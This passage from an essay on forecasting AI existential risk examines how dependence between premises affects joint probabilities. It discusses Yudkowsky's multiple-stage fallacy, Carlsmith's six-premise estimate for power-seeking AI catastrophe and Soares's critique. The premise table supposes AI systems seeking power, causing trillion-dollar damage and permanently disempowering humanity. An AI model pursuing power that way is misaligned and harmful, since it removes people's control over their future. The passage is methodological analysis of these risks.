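The panel may also amount to little more than two independent forecasters, whether the members of each faction copied one author or reasoned separately from one view of intelligence. A faction's size is therefore a poor guide to how much weight it deserves. Suppose the panel has 100 members and the believers recruit 100 more people who repeat their estimates. The average joint probability rises from 36.5% to 55%, although the recruits add no new evidence about AI. If the organizer instead weighted each faction by how likely its view was to be right, and gave the believers'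 view a 30% chance, the average would be 22%.

### The dispute over multiplying premises

Writers on AI risk have argued for years about whether multiplying the probabilities of several premises makes a catastrophe look too unlikely. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* illustrates the problem with an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. After Trump had passed four stages, this reasoning implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74%.

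Yudkowsky's main objection was that a forecaster must estimate the probability of each stage assuming all the earlier ones have happened. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster first thought. Yudkowsky argued that people find it hard to adjust enough for a surprise they only imagine. He also thought they overlook other routes to the same outcome and avoid extreme probabilities, so a longer list of stages gives a lower answer. A commenter on his post quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting project, who recalled that its top forecasters used such chains of stages all the time.

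The best-known chain of this kind for AI is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which estimates the chance of a catastrophe by 2070. Each probability in the chain is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
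| Safe systems are much harder to build than tempting ones that would seek power in unintended ways | 40% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith multiplied his probabilities for six premises, each conditional on the earlier ones, and got about 5%, though he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. He put less emphasis than some earlier writers on foom and on one actor dominating the world, so this is not an estimate for the three takeover beliefs. But he faced the same difficulty with dependence, and warned that people may underestimate how correlated the premises are because it is hard to imagine having learned that the earlier ones were true. As a check, he restated the argument with three premises and again got about 5%, but he admitted that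 he was used to thinking in terms of six.

Nate Soares thought the estimate was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argued that if the first few stages happen as predicted, some underlying force probably connects them, so the later stages become much more likely. His own estimates were 77% with three premises and 69% with six. He took the difference as a sign that he hadn't fully allowed for the problem himself.

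Carlsmith replied that some predictions do require several separate things to happen. Someone who expects to win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them should multiply small probabilities. He thought that when an underlying factor connects the premises, the forecaster should make that factor a premise too. The 15% calculation includes the view of intelligence as a premise for this reason.

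Carlsmith was also considering a stronger connection between AI systems causing a trillion dollars of damage and taking power from everyone. But dependence explains only part of the difference between 5% and 77%. He and Soares also disagreed about how soon advanced AI would arrive, how hard it would be to make safe, and how well society would respond to early accidents.

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong post, found that reviewers of Carlsmith's work who gave one premise a high probability tended to give others high probabilities too, but it reported almost no confidence in this result. Even a reliable result would have shown only that the reviewers' opinions were correlated, which could happen because they shared a theory or had friends in common. Carlsmith noted that the people he talked to most about AI risk were "heavily selected for being concerned" about it.

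Carlsmith's suggestions for what might connect the premises include a fast, concentrated takeoff, general incompetence in society, and "Eliezer is right about stuff in general". The first two would be causes in the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky's reliability would connect the premises only in the mind of an observer, who would have more reason to trust him about the other premises after seeing him proved right about one.

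People who took all three takeover beliefs from Yudkowsky can therefore have some reason to treat them as dependent, even without an argument that connects the events. In the earlier example, an observer thought Yudkowsky was equally likely to be right 90% or 50% of the time, and so gave each claim a 70% chance on his word alone. Multiplying three such chances gives 34%, but the correct joint probability is the average of 0.9³ and 0.5³, or 43%. This is an increase of about a quarter, much smaller than the fivefold increase from a shared view of intelligence. The difference arises because each claim still has a 50% chance if Yudkowsky is unreliable, but only a 10% chance if the view of intelligence is wrong.
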